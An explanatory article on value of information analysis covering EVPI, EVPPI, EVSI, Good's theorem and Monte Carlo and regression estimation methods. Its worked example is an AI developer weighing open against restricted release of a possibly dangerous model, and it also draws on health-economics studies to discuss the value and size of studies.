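# Value of information analysis for choosing research and evaluations on AI risk

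## When is information worth paying for?

Value of information analysis estimates how much a decision would improve, on average, if the person making it could learn something first. It is part of decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Health economists use it to judge whether a new treatment needs another trial before a health service pays for it, and analysts also apply it to environmental and climate policy. Some researchers now propose using it to decide which tests to run on AI systems before release and which open questions about AI risks to study first.

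In value of information analysis, information has value only to the extent that it leads to better choices. The calculation excludes other reasons for wanting to know things, such as curiosity.

### The parts of a decision

Every value of information analysis starts from a decision problem. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes such a problem as a list of actions the decision-maker can take and a list of states of the world, which are the facts the decision-maker does not know and cannot control. Each state has a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before any new evidence, and a posterior probability, which is how likely it seems afterward. Each combination of an action and a state has a payoff, a number for how good the result would be. If there is time to gather evidence before acting, the problem also includes the studies one could run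 and the results each could produce.

An action's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs in each possible state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. The decision rule is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose an AI developer has finished a new model and must choose between open release to everybody and restricted release to vetted users. The model is either safe or dangerous, and the developer puts the probability that it is dangerous at 0.2.

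| Action | Payoff if safe (0.8) | Payoff if dangerous (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Open release has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Restricted release is worth 60 either way, so the developer restricts the release.

If p is the chance of danger, open release has an expected payoff of 100 − 400p. Restricting has a payoff of 60, so the two actions tie when p is 0.1. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. Below a 10% chance of danger the developer should release openly, and above it the developer should restrict. Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same figure. Restricting a safe model loses 40, the gap between 100 and 60, and opening a dangerous one loses 360, the gap between 60 and −300. The threshold is therefore 40 / (40 + 360). Since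 the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first, open release makes sense only if safety is at least nine times as likely as danger.

All of this depends on numbers that somebody has to supply. Raiffa and Schlaifer expected the complaint that such numbers are arbitrary. They replied that a responsible decision-maker's preferences and judgements usually rest on a good deal of evidence, and that writing them down as numbers helps in reaching a decision consistent with that evidence. This defence is easier to accept for a factory process with years of records than for a kind of AI model that nobody has released before. They claimed less for the list of actions. The decision-maker picks out what they called the "reasonable contenders" by intuition before doing the mathematics, which does not check that choice.

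### What certainty would be worth

Now suppose that the developer could consult someone who knows for sure whether the model is dangerous. Before the consultation there is still a 0.8 chance that the answer will be "safe", in which case the developer will release openly and get 100, and a 0.2 chance that it will be "dangerous", in which case the developer will restrict and get 60. The expected payoff with the consultation still to come is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60, or 92. Without it the figure is 60. The difference, 32, is the expected value of perfect information, which analysts shorten to EVPI:

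EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

Here a stands for the action, θ for the state, U for the payoff, and E for the average over states, weighted by their prior probabilities. The expected value of perfect information is the expected value of the maximum payoff minus the maximum expected payoff. The developer learns the state before picking an action in the first term, but picks without knowing it in the second.

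No study of the model's safety can be worth more than 32 to this developer, so the developer can reject one that costs 33, whatever its design. This assumes that the price and payoffs are measured on the same scale and that the developer is risk-neutral on that scale. A study priced below 32 may or may not be worth buying. A real test misses some dangers and raises some false alarms, so it is worth less than 32, by an amount that depends on its design.

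A shorter calculation gives the same number. Without more information, the developer will restrict the model. That is a mistake if the model is safe, which has probability 0.8, and the mistake loses 40, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 40 = 32. EVPI is always the expected loss from the chance that the currently best action is the wrong one. The −300 does not appear because the developer already avoids that outcome by restricting. Certainty would let the developer avoid restricting a safe model.

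The answer changes a good deal as the prior moves.

| Chance of danger | Best action now | Expected payoff now | With perfect information | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Open | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| 0.1 | Either | 60 | 96 | 36 |
| 0.2 | Restricted | 60 | 92 | 32 |
| 0.5 | Restricted | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | Restricted | 60 | 60 | 0 |

EVPI is zero when the probability of danger, p, is 0 or 1, because there is nothing left to learn. It peaks at the threshold, where it is 36. It is lower at 0.5 because the developer, though least sure there whether the model is dangerous, is quite sure what to do. EVPI also rises much faster below the threshold than it falls above it. Below the threshold it is 360p, because the possible error is openly releasing a dangerous model; above the threshold it is 40(1 − p), because the possible error is needless caution. A developer whose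 estimate of p rises from 1% to 5% therefore has five times as much reason to investigate, while one whose estimate rises from 20% to 24% has slightly less reason than before.

### Evidence that cannot change the action

The developer can commission investigators to look for a dangerous capability. They have an even chance of proving the model is dangerous if it is, and they never produce a false proof. The developer's prior probability of danger is 0.2, so there is a one in ten chance that the investigators find proof. That would raise the probability of danger to 1, and the developer would restrict the release, as it was already going to do. In the other nine cases out of ten, the investigators find nothing and the probability of danger falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. That is still above the threshold, so the developer still restricts the release.

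So the investigation is worth nothing to this decision, even though it has a real chance of settling whether the model is dangerous. Evidence has value for a decision only if some possible result would change the action, no matter how surprising or interesting the result would be.

An investigation's value is specific to the decision being analyzed. Proof of danger might lead the developer to retrain the model or warn other companies, and an analysis that included those actions could find the same investigation well worth its price. A value of zero is only as trustworthy as the list of actions considered, which Raiffa and Schlaifer conceded comes from intuition.

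### Where the method came from

Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalled that his colleague Robert Schlaifer had trained as a classical Greek scholar, and that Harvard Business School put him in charge of statistics when its only statistician retired. Schlaifer read the standard works by himself, decided they were wrong, and began to teach a version in which probabilities came from managers' own judgements and every inference served a decision. He published his textbook, *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*, in 1959. Raiffa tutored him in mathematics, and they published a book together two years later.

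That book separates two problems. In terminal analysis, the decision-maker already has the results and chooses an action. In preposterior analysis, no study has begun, and the decision-maker chooses which study to run, if any. To do this, the decision-maker works backwards, finding the best action and its expected payoff for each result a study might produce, then averaging those payoffs, weighted by how likely each result seems today. Raiffa taught this to business students as a tree with four steps, in which the decision-maker picks a study, sees a result that depends on chance, picks a final action, and then learns the true state. Ronald Howard of Stanford, who by Raiffa's account came up with the name "decision analysis" independently, published the paper *Information Value Theory* in 1966.

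### Good's theorem

A year after Howard's paper, the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note on why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, a question that had bothered philosophers for decades. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes how A. J. Ayer posed the question in 1957 with the example of a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer was arguing against the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, and it is hard to explain why the bettor should use the second.

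Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers a person's expected utility (the expected payoff on that person's own scale). The observation raises expected utility unless the same action is best whatever the result.

The proof is short. Let g(k, j) be the part of action j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation gives result k. Written out, g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, where the Hᵢ are the possible states, Eₖ is the k-th result, and uᵢⱼ is the utility of action j in state i. Someone who chooses now must take one action for all the results together, and can get at most the largest of the sums. Someone who looks first takes the best action for each result separately. Good's theorem is then the inequality

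Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

and a sum of maxima is never smaller than a maximum of sums. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare it to taxation. If the government's aim is the highest total income, and each American State gets whichever tax regime is best for its own residents, the national total will be at least as high as under any uniform regime.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows the same result on a graph for a choice among three acts. For the release decision, the graph plots the expected payoff of the best action against the probability of danger, p. The curve falls from 100 at p = 0 to 60 at p = 0.1, then stays flat to p = 1. It is convex because it is the upper edge of several straight lines, one for each action. A study will move the developer's probability to one of several new points, and the average of those points must equal the prior, as Tamuz (2026) notes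 in *The Value and Cost of Information*. The expected payoff with a two-result study is therefore the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points on the curve. Because the curve is convex, this line is never below it, and the gap between them at the prior is the value of the study. With perfect information, the line joins the two ends of the curve, and at p = 0.2 its height is 92, which is 32 above the curve. The investigators' two results, at 0.11 and 1, are both on the flat part of the curve, so there is no gap and their study has no value for this decision.

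The theorem depends on several assumptions. The information must be free in every respect, which Ahmed and Salow take to include time and lost opportunities as well as money. Looking must not change the state of the world or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, so it can't be used when it is needed. The chooser must also be certain that they will revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. Finally, the proof needs the standard theory of expected utility, with one definite number for each probability. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the proof does not extend to people whose beliefs are imprecise. Schwarz collects other failures in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, including a plot summary that spoils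 a crime novel.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem only concerns expected results, so a free tip can still be wrong and lose the bet. The expectation is also based on the chooser's own prior, and someone whose prior is badly off has no assurance of actually doing better. The theorem does not require the evidence to be learned with certainty. Skyrms argues that people need only trust the way they are about to change their minds, which means that, supposing their later probability for some claim will be 0.7, they would assign it 0.7 now.

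Good had forerunners, some of whom he did not know about. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages, which Skyrms found in the archives in 1986. Torsell credits a closely related argument to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931. The statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

### Comparing one study with another

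Good compared gathering evidence with not gathering it. A developer who can afford only one of two studies needs to compare the studies with each other. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, examined how far this can be done without knowing what the decision is. He defined one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician can achieve with the first any set of expected losses that is achievable with the second.

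Blackwell connected this definition with a second one that does not involve decisions. If adding random noise to the result of the first experiment can reproduce the second experiment, later writers call the second a garbling of the first. For example, if a clerk sometimes miscopies a laboratory report, the copy is a garbling of the original, and nobody could expect to choose better with the copy than with the original, whatever they had to decide. Blackwell proved that a garbling is never more informative than the original experiment, and that the two definitions are equivalent when there are only two states. He generalised the result in 1953.

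Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of experiments unordered. One such pair is the investigators who look for proof of danger and a second team, which has an even chance of proving that a safe model is safe and never clears a dangerous one. At the developer's prior of 0.2, the first team is worth nothing, as before. The second has a 0.4 chance of delivering proof of safety, which would raise the payoff from 60 to 100, so it is worth 16. At a prior of 0.05, the developer would release openly without further information. The first team then has a 0.025 chance of turning a payoff of −300 into one of 60, so it is worth 9. The second is worth nothing, because if it fails to prove safety, the chance of danger rises only to about 0.095, just short of the threshold. Neither team outranks the other because which is worth more depends on the prior, so the developer could not use a single score for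 informativeness to decide which to hire.

Repeating experiments removes some of this ambiguity. Tamuz's notes give a result for decisions with finitely many actions and a single best action in each state. With more independent repetitions of an experiment, the chance of choosing wrongly shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the experiment but not on the payoffs or the prior. If two experiments have different rates, the one with the faster rate eventually becomes more valuable in every such decision, though the number of repetitions needed varies by decision.

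## How is the value of removing uncertainty calculated?

The release decision so far has one unknown with two possible values, so its EVPI can be calculated in one line. Most decision models are far larger. *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations* (Oakley, Brennan and colleagues, 2010) uses a model of multiple sclerosis drugs with 128 uncertain inputs, which have too many combinations to list. For models like this, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for every input from its probability distribution, calculate what each option would yield with those values, and repeat this thousands of times.

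To see how this works in the release decision, suppose that the AI model is dangerous only if it has a dangerous capability and the developer's standard safeguards also fail. The capability has a probability of 0.4 and the safeguard failure has an independent probability of 0.5, so the chance of danger is still 0.2. The payoffs also stay the same.

### EVPI from simulated draws

Each row of this table is one draw of the two inputs, with the payoff of each action.

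| Draw | Dangerous capability | Safeguards | Open release | Restricted release | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | Hold | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | Present | Hold | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | Absent | Fail | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | Present | Fail | −300 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | Absent | Fail | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Average | | | 20 | 60 | 92 |

Someone who knew the inputs would take the best action in each row, for an average of 92. Someone who doesn't know them has to pick one column, and the better column averages 60. The estimated EVPI is the difference, 32. For N draws θ₁ to θ_N, the formula is

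EVPI ≈ (1/N) Σₙ maxₐ U(a, θₙ) − maxₐ (1/N) Σₙ U(a, θₙ)

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes an equivalent calculation. For each draw, the analyst records how much better the best action is than the one the decision-maker would choose today. Here the gains are 40, 40, 40, 0 and 40, which also average 32.

The five draws give the right answer because exactly one of them is dangerous, which happens in only about 41% of random sets of five. About a third of such sets contain no dangerous draw, and the estimate is then zero because open release is best in every row. More draws reduce the error, but slowly. Giles and Goda (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, note that the number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Estimating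 EVPI still takes little computation, since each draw needs only one run of the model per option.

### Learning one input

No single study is likely to settle everything at once. The developer might hire one team to look for the capability and another to attack the safeguards, and would like to know what each answer is worth. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the gain from learning one input, or one group of inputs, exactly:

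EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[maxₐ E_ψ|φ[U(a, φ, ψ)]] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

Here φ is the input that the developer would learn, ψ is all the other inputs, and θ is φ and ψ together. The inner expectation, E_ψ|φ, averages over the inputs that are still unknown after the developer learns φ.

| Answer | Probability | Chance of danger | Expected payoff of open release | Payoff of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability absent | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
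| Capability present | 0.4 | 0.5 | −100 | 60 |
| Safeguards hold | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.5 | 0.4 | −60 | 60 |

Learning about the capability gives an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. The developer can get 60 now, so the EVPPI of the capability is 24. Learning about the safeguards gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, so their EVPPI is 20. A study of one input alone can't be worth more than that input's EVPPI.

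The inner expectation is needed because a developer who finds the capability still does not know whether the safeguards will hold, so it has to average 100 and −300 before choosing. An analyst who instead picked the best action for each combination of capability and safeguards would get 32, the EVPI, by assuming that the developer also knows whether the safeguards will hold.

The inner average is easy to calculate here. Strong, Oakley and Brennan point out in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (2013) that it also has an exact solution when payoffs are linear in the inputs or are sums of products of independent inputs. For other models, analysts usually have to estimate it.

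### Nested simulation

The most direct estimate uses two loops. The outer loop draws values for the input of interest. For each value, the inner loop draws the remaining inputs many times and averages each option's payoff. The analyst keeps the highest average for each value, then takes the mean of those highest averages.

If the inner loop has too few draws, the estimate comes out too high on average. Suppose the outer loop has drawn "capability present". The best action is then to restrict, which yields 60. With a single inner draw, however, the safeguards hold half the time, and the analyst then records 100 because open release appears to yield that much. The estimated EVPPI for the capability therefore averages 32 instead of 24. The average falls to 28 with two inner draws, 25 with four, and about 24.02 with ten. Adding outer draws does not remove this bias, so a million of them with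 one inner draw each would still give an estimate very close to 32.

The highest of several noisy averages tends to be one that chance has raised. The same inequality underlies Good's theorem, but here the extra payoff comes from sampling noise rather than from anything the developer could learn.

Oakley and colleagues measured the bias in an invented model that compares two drugs using nineteen inputs. The true value of learning one drug's response rate was about 15% of the EVPI. With ten inner draws, the bias more than doubled the estimate. With 500, the bias was about a quarter of a percentage point. Analysts can detect random error by watching the estimate move as outer draws accumulate, but they can't detect the bias this way. Oakley and colleagues therefore proposed predicting the bias before the main calculation with a trial of 630 model runs (21 outer draws with 30 inner draws each).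 In their two simpler test models, the predictions had the right order of magnitude.

Nested simulation is reliable if the inner loop has enough draws and the analyst can draw the remaining inputs conditional on the one learned, which may be difficult when inputs are correlated. It also needs a fast model. One run of the multiple sclerosis model took about seven seconds, so 10,000 draws in each loop would have taken 22 years for a single input. Oakley and colleagues judged that they would probably need at least a million runs, which would have taken 81 days, so they used a faster statistical approximation of the model.

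### Regression on existing draws

Strong and colleagues found a way to do without the inner loop. Their starting point is that the payoff in each simulated draw equals the average payoff for that value of the input of interest, plus an error caused by all the other inputs:

U(a, θₙ) = g(a, φₙ) + εₙ

The error averages zero, and the function g is the inner expectation the analyst needs. The analyst can therefore estimate g by regression, using the draws made for the EVPI calculation as data. This means fitting a flexible curve to each option's payoffs, replacing the payoffs with the fitted values, and comparing the average of each row's highest value with the highest column average, as before.

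With a yes-or-no input, the fitted value is a group average. In the five draws above, open release averages −100 in the two rows with the capability and 100 in the three without it. If we replace the values in the open release column with these averages, the row maxima are 100, 60, 100, 60 and 100. Their average is 84, so the estimated EVPPI is 24. The same steps for the safeguards give 16, below the true value of 20, because the safeguards happened to fail in three of the five draws instead of half.

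Strong and colleagues compared the methods on a version of the nineteen-input drug model. This table shows their estimates of the value of learning both drugs' response rates. The true value is £248 per patient.

| Method | Model runs | Estimate (£) | Standard error (£) | Estimated upward bias (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, 10 outer × 1,000 inner | 10,000 | 233 | 140 | 1 |
| Nested, 100 outer × 100 inner | 10,000 | 223 | 49 | 14 |
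| Nested, 1,000 outer × 10 inner | 10,000 | 352 | 25 | 131 |
| Regression | 10,000 | 235 | 16 | 2 |

With a fixed number of runs, nested simulation can reduce scatter only by increasing bias, and regression did better than every split of the runs tested. Nested simulation would need an estimated ten million runs to do as well. The regression took less than a second, and its speed does not depend on how slow the underlying model is.

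Regression works well when there are few inputs of interest and payoffs change smoothly with them. The version in the table is a generalized additive model, which in its simplest form adds together one smooth curve per input. If the inputs interact, the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five coefficients per input, six interacting inputs need 5⁶ = 15,625 coefficients, which is more than the 10,000 draws available to estimate them. Strong and colleagues recommend Gaussian process regression for larger groups of inputs. It assumes that similar inputs have similar payoffs, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of draws. The free software package voi switches to Gaussian processes by default for five or more inputs, according to the tutorial *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*.

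Jackson and colleagues, who wrote about the same package, warn that no regression method is reliable in every case and advise trying more than one. They needed more than 5,000 draws in their example, and they say that groups of more than about fifteen inputs are an unsolved problem. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods*, consider regression impractical when the group is large and the estimates of its inputs are highly correlated.

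### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo is a form of nested simulation that needs less computation in such cases. It starts with a rough estimate from very few inner draws, then estimates how much the answer would change each time the number of inner draws doubled.

For the capability, the average estimate with one inner draw is 32. Using two draws lowers it by 4, four draws by another 3, and eight draws by about another 0.94. Later corrections are tiny, and all the corrections add up to 8, which leaves the correct value of 24.

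Giles and Goda estimate each correction by splitting a batch of inner draws in half. They find the best action's average payoff in each half, take the mean of the two, and subtract the best action's average payoff in the whole batch. If the same action is best in both halves and in the whole, the result is exactly zero. In large batches this nearly always happens unless the outer draw lies close to a tie between two actions. The corrections from large batches therefore vary little, so a few large batches are enough and most of the computing goes into small ones.

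The multilevel method saves more computation as the required accuracy rises. Making the error ten times smaller multiplies the computation needed by between 1,000 and 10,000 for ordinary nested simulation, and by about 100 for the multilevel method. Giles and Goda prove the figure for the multilevel method under three conditions. Payoffs must not have extreme tails, the input of interest must seldom fall near a value where the best actions tie, and the gap between the best action and the next best must widen at least in proportion to the distance from the tie. If either condition about ties fails, the computation grows only slightly faster, as long as the payoffs have finite variance. Neither result would cover a model of catastrophe with infinite variance.

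On the drug model, the multilevel method estimated the value of learning the response rates at £248, with a typical error of about £1. It used about 41 million inner draws, roughly a tenth of the number needed for nested simulation but thousands of times as many as regression used for its rougher estimate. The method suits fast models and analysts who need precision, or groups of inputs too large for regression. A related construction in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) removes the bias entirely.

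### Values that do not add up

In the release decision, the EVPPI is 24 for the capability and 20 for the safeguards. These add to 44, but learning both is worth only 32. There is a 0.3 probability that the capability is absent and the safeguards hold. In that case, either answer alone is enough for the developer to release openly and gain 40, and the other answer adds nothing. Adding the two EVPPIs counts that gain twice, which overstates the value of learning both by 0.3 × 40 = 12.

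In larger models too, the values of learning separate groups of inputs can add up to more than the EVPI. In another of Strong and colleagues' drug models, learning how well the drugs work and how much patients benefit from a response is worth £587, and learning how patients move between states of health over time is worth £417. Together these come to £1,004, but the EVPI is only £775, even though the two groups of inputs are independent.

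The values of removing each uncertainty separately can also add up to less than the value of removing them all together. Jackson and colleagues analyse a policy to halve air pollution from transport, which a government would adopt if it expected the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. Removing all uncertainty would be worth the equivalent of 31 strokes prevented. Learning only the share of pollution that comes from transport would be worth 14, learning only the relation between pollution and stroke would be worth 5, and learning only the background level of pollution would be worth less than 1. These add up to less than 20 because the government would sometimes need to learn more than one of these quantities to change its decision.

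In an extreme case, inputs can be worth learning together even though each is worth nothing by itself. Suppose the capability and the safeguard failure each had a probability of 0.09. The chance of danger would be 0.0081, so the developer would release openly. Confirming only one of them would raise that chance to 0.09, still below the threshold of 0.1, so both EVPPIs would be zero. Confirming both would make the developer restrict and avoid a loss of 360, so learning both inputs would be worth 0.0081 × 360, or about 2.9.

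Analysts therefore can't rule out an input just because its own EVPPI is zero, or value a research programme by adding up the values of its parts. They need to calculate the joint EVPPI of all the inputs a study would inform. Jackson and colleagues treat the four numbers that describe the curve relating pollution to stroke as one group because any new data on the curve would bear on all four.

### Variance and decisions

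A common way to rank uncertainties is by how much each contributes to the variance of the model's output. This ranking can differ sharply from the ranking by EVPPI.

Suppose the payoffs are the same, but the chance of danger depends on two other independent inputs. The first is the number of malicious users the model will attract. Learning only this would move the developer's estimate of the chance of danger from 0.2 to either 0.12 or 0.28, with equal probability. The second is whether a new filter works, and the probability that it does is 0.2. Learning only this would move the estimate to 0.08 if the filter works and 0.23 if it does not. The effects of the two inputs add together.

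| Input | Chance of danger once known | Share of variance | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 0.12 or 0.28 | 64% | 0 |
| New filter | 0.08 or 0.23 | 36% | 1.6 |

The number of malicious users accounts for most of the variance, but learning it would not change the decision, because the developer would restrict the release whether the estimate was 0.12 or 0.28. There is a one-in-five chance of good news about the filter, which would lower the estimate to 0.08. That is below the threshold, so open release would be worth 100 − 400 × 0.08 = 68, 8 more than restricting.

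An input can also account for most of the variance while affecting every option equally. For example, harm from other companies' models might make up most of the uncertainty in an estimate of total harm from AI. If that harm will be the same whatever this developer does, knowing its size cannot help with the release decision. Strong and colleagues note that EVPI does not change when an analyst restates each option's payoff as a difference from a baseline option. Subtracting the baseline removes anything the options have in common.

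### When there is no explicit decision

Sometimes analysts only have to report an estimate, which various people may use later for purposes of their own. Jackson and colleagues fit this into the same framework by treating the choice of what number to report as the decision. The loss is the squared difference between the reported number and the truth. The best report is then the mean of the analyst's probability distribution, and its expected loss is the variance. Perfect information would remove all of that variance, so the EVPI is var(Y), where Y is the quantity of interest. For a single input φ,

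EVPPI(φ) = var(Y) − E_φ[var(Y | φ)]

which is the reduction in variance the analyst can expect from learning φ. Under this loss, the variance ranking is the correct one, because every improvement in the estimate counts whether or not it changes anybody's action.

Before anyone proposes a policy, the pollution model can estimate how many strokes a year halving transport emissions would prevent. The estimate is 375, with a standard deviation of 188. Learning the share of pollution that comes from transport would reduce the standard deviation to about 135, which removes almost half the variance. Learning the relation between pollution and stroke would reduce it the second most. The ranking is the same for the decision about the 500-stroke policy, but the example of the malicious users and the filter shows that the two rankings can differ.

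These values depend on which uncertainties the analyst includes in the model. Jackson and colleagues also considered evidence on transport's share that comes from other places and may be biased for the area being studied. When they raised the likely limit on that bias from 20% to 50%, local measurements became more valuable relative to the total uncertainty, and further data from elsewhere became less valuable.

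Variance reductions are in squared units, so comparing them with the cost of a study requires deciding how much a given reduction is worth. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, whereas in the release decision, opening a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one. A developer that already knows which decision it will use the estimate for should therefore calculate the value of information from that decision's payoffs.

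## How large should a study or evaluation be?

EVPI and EVPPI assume that the decision-maker learns something exactly, which real studies rarely allow. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the expected gain from a particular study of stated design and size:

EVSI = E_X[maxₐ E_θ|X[U(a, θ)]] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

Here X is the study's result, which is not yet known. This calculation is Raiffa and Schlaifer's preposterior analysis, in which the first term averages the payoff of the best action over every result the study could produce.

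### Two imperfect tests

Suppose the developer in the release example can run one of two tests for danger. Both have a specificity of 0.9, so they clear nine in ten safe models. The stronger test has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it flags eight in ten dangerous models. The weaker test has a sensitivity of 0.5.

| Test | Result | Probability | Chance of danger | Expected payoff of open release | Payoff of best action |
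|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Clear | 0.76 | 0.05 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Stronger | Flag | 0.24 | 0.67 | −166.7 | 60 |
| Weaker | Clear | 0.82 | 0.12 | 51.2 | 60 |
| Weaker | Flag | 0.18 | 0.56 | −122.2 | 60 |

With the stronger test, the expected payoff is 0.76 × 78.9 + 0.24 × 60 = 74.4, so the test's EVSI is 14.4, a little under half the EVPI of 32. With the weaker test, a flag nearly triples the chance of danger and a clear result cuts it from 0.2 to 0.12. Since 0.12 is still above the threshold of 0.1, the developer would restrict the release after either result, so the weaker test's EVSI is zero.

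A quicker calculation gives the same result. A developer who opens every cleared model gains 40 on each safe one and loses 360 on each dangerous one. The expected gain is 0.72 × 40 − 0.04 × 360 = 14.4 with the stronger test and 28.8 − 36 = −7.2 with the weaker one, so the developer does better by ignoring the weaker test. With a specificity of 0.9, a test has to catch more than 60% of dangerous models to be worth anything to this developer.

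The answer also depends on the prior. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, which deals with medical diagnosis, gives formulas for the range of priors in which a test is worth its cost. With the release payoffs, they become

lowest prior = [40(1 − Sp) + c] / [40(1 − Sp) + 360 Se]

highest prior = [40 Sp − c] / [40 Sp + 360(1 − Se)]

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and c is the cost of the test. If it is free, the stronger test is useful for priors between 1.4% and 33%. At a cost of 5, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 29%. The weaker test, even if free, is useful only between 2.2% and 17%, so a developer who began with a 15% chance of danger would have a reason to run it.

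### A study whose size can vary

Those tests had a fixed size. To see what happens as a study grows, suppose, with invented figures, that a health service is choosing between its current treatment and a new one. The service's best guess is that the new treatment's net benefit is £500 higher per patient. Its uncertainty about this difference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £1,000. A study would recruit pairs of patients, one on each treatment. Each pair gives one measurement of the difference, with a standard deviation of £5,000 because patients vary so much.

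Without a study, the service would adopt the new treatment. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula for the EVPI is

EVPI = σ L(|μ|/σ), where L(z) = φ(z) − z[1 − Φ(z)]

L is the unit normal loss function, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. Here z is 0.5 and L(0.5) is 0.198, so the EVPI is about £198 per patient.

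The same function gives the EVSI. A study will move the service's estimate away from £500 by an amount that nobody can know in advance, and larger studies can be expected to move it further. With n pairs, the standard deviation of the new estimate, as seen before the study, is

sₙ = σ √(n / (n + n₀)), where n₀ = (5,000/1,000)² = 25

and the EVSI is sₙ L(|μ|/sₙ). The number n₀ is what Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the expected value of sample information efficiently*, call the prior effective sample size. It means that the service already knows as much as 25 pairs would have told it. A study of 25 pairs gives an EVSI of about £100 per patient, and one of 100 pairs gives about £161. Four times the data adds 61% to the value, because the EVSI can never pass £198.

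### The best size

The gain applies to every patient whose treatment depends on the decision, while the service pays for the study once. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the EVSI for all those patients minus the study's cost. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and the study costs £200,000 to set up plus £1,000 per pair.

| Pairs | EVSI per patient (£) | EVSI for 10,000 patients (£ million) | Cost (£ million) | ENBS (£ million) |
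|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 135 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 161 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| 190 | 177 | 1.77 | 0.39 | 1.38 |
| 400 | 187 | 1.87 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 785 | 192 | 1.92 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The best size is 190 pairs, where one more pair would cost about as much as it would add. The ENBS curve is quite flat near its peak, and 100 pairs would give 95% of the maximum. Getting the size roughly right is therefore enough, at least if the service has to fix it in advance.

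The number of patients the decision affects matters much more. With only 1,000 patients, perfect information would be worth £198,000 in total, which is less than the cost of setting up the study, so the service should not run a study of any size. With 100,000 patients, the best size would be about 640 pairs. The count should exclude patients treated before the results are available. Similarly, if a developer will replace an AI model within months, a slow evaluation may finish too late to improve more than a few decisions.

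It is also easy to make a mistake when scaling up from one patient to a population. Caulley, Krijkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, calculated an EVPI of $5,700 per patient for treating a kind of pituitary tumour. They multiplied it by 3,000 new patients a year for 20 years to get $342 million. They also reported that further studies would be worth between $24,000 and $500,000 "per case". No study can be worth more per case than perfect information, so either those figures or their label must be wrong.

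### Statistical power and significance

Researchers usually choose the size of a randomized trial by a different method. They pick a difference they want to be able to detect and recruit enough people to have a good chance, called the power, of a statistically significant result if the true difference is that large. Kunst and colleagues object that this method leaves out how else the money could be spent, so it can justify a large and expensive trial whose findings have little value to society.

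In the invented example, detecting a difference of £500 with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level takes 785 pairs. That is four times the best size, and its ENBS is almost a third lower. The power calculation gives 785 pairs whether the decision affects a thousand patients or ten million, although no study is worthwhile for a thousand and the best size for ten million is about 6,600 pairs. Detecting a difference of £1,000 would take 196 pairs, which is very close to the best size only by coincidence.

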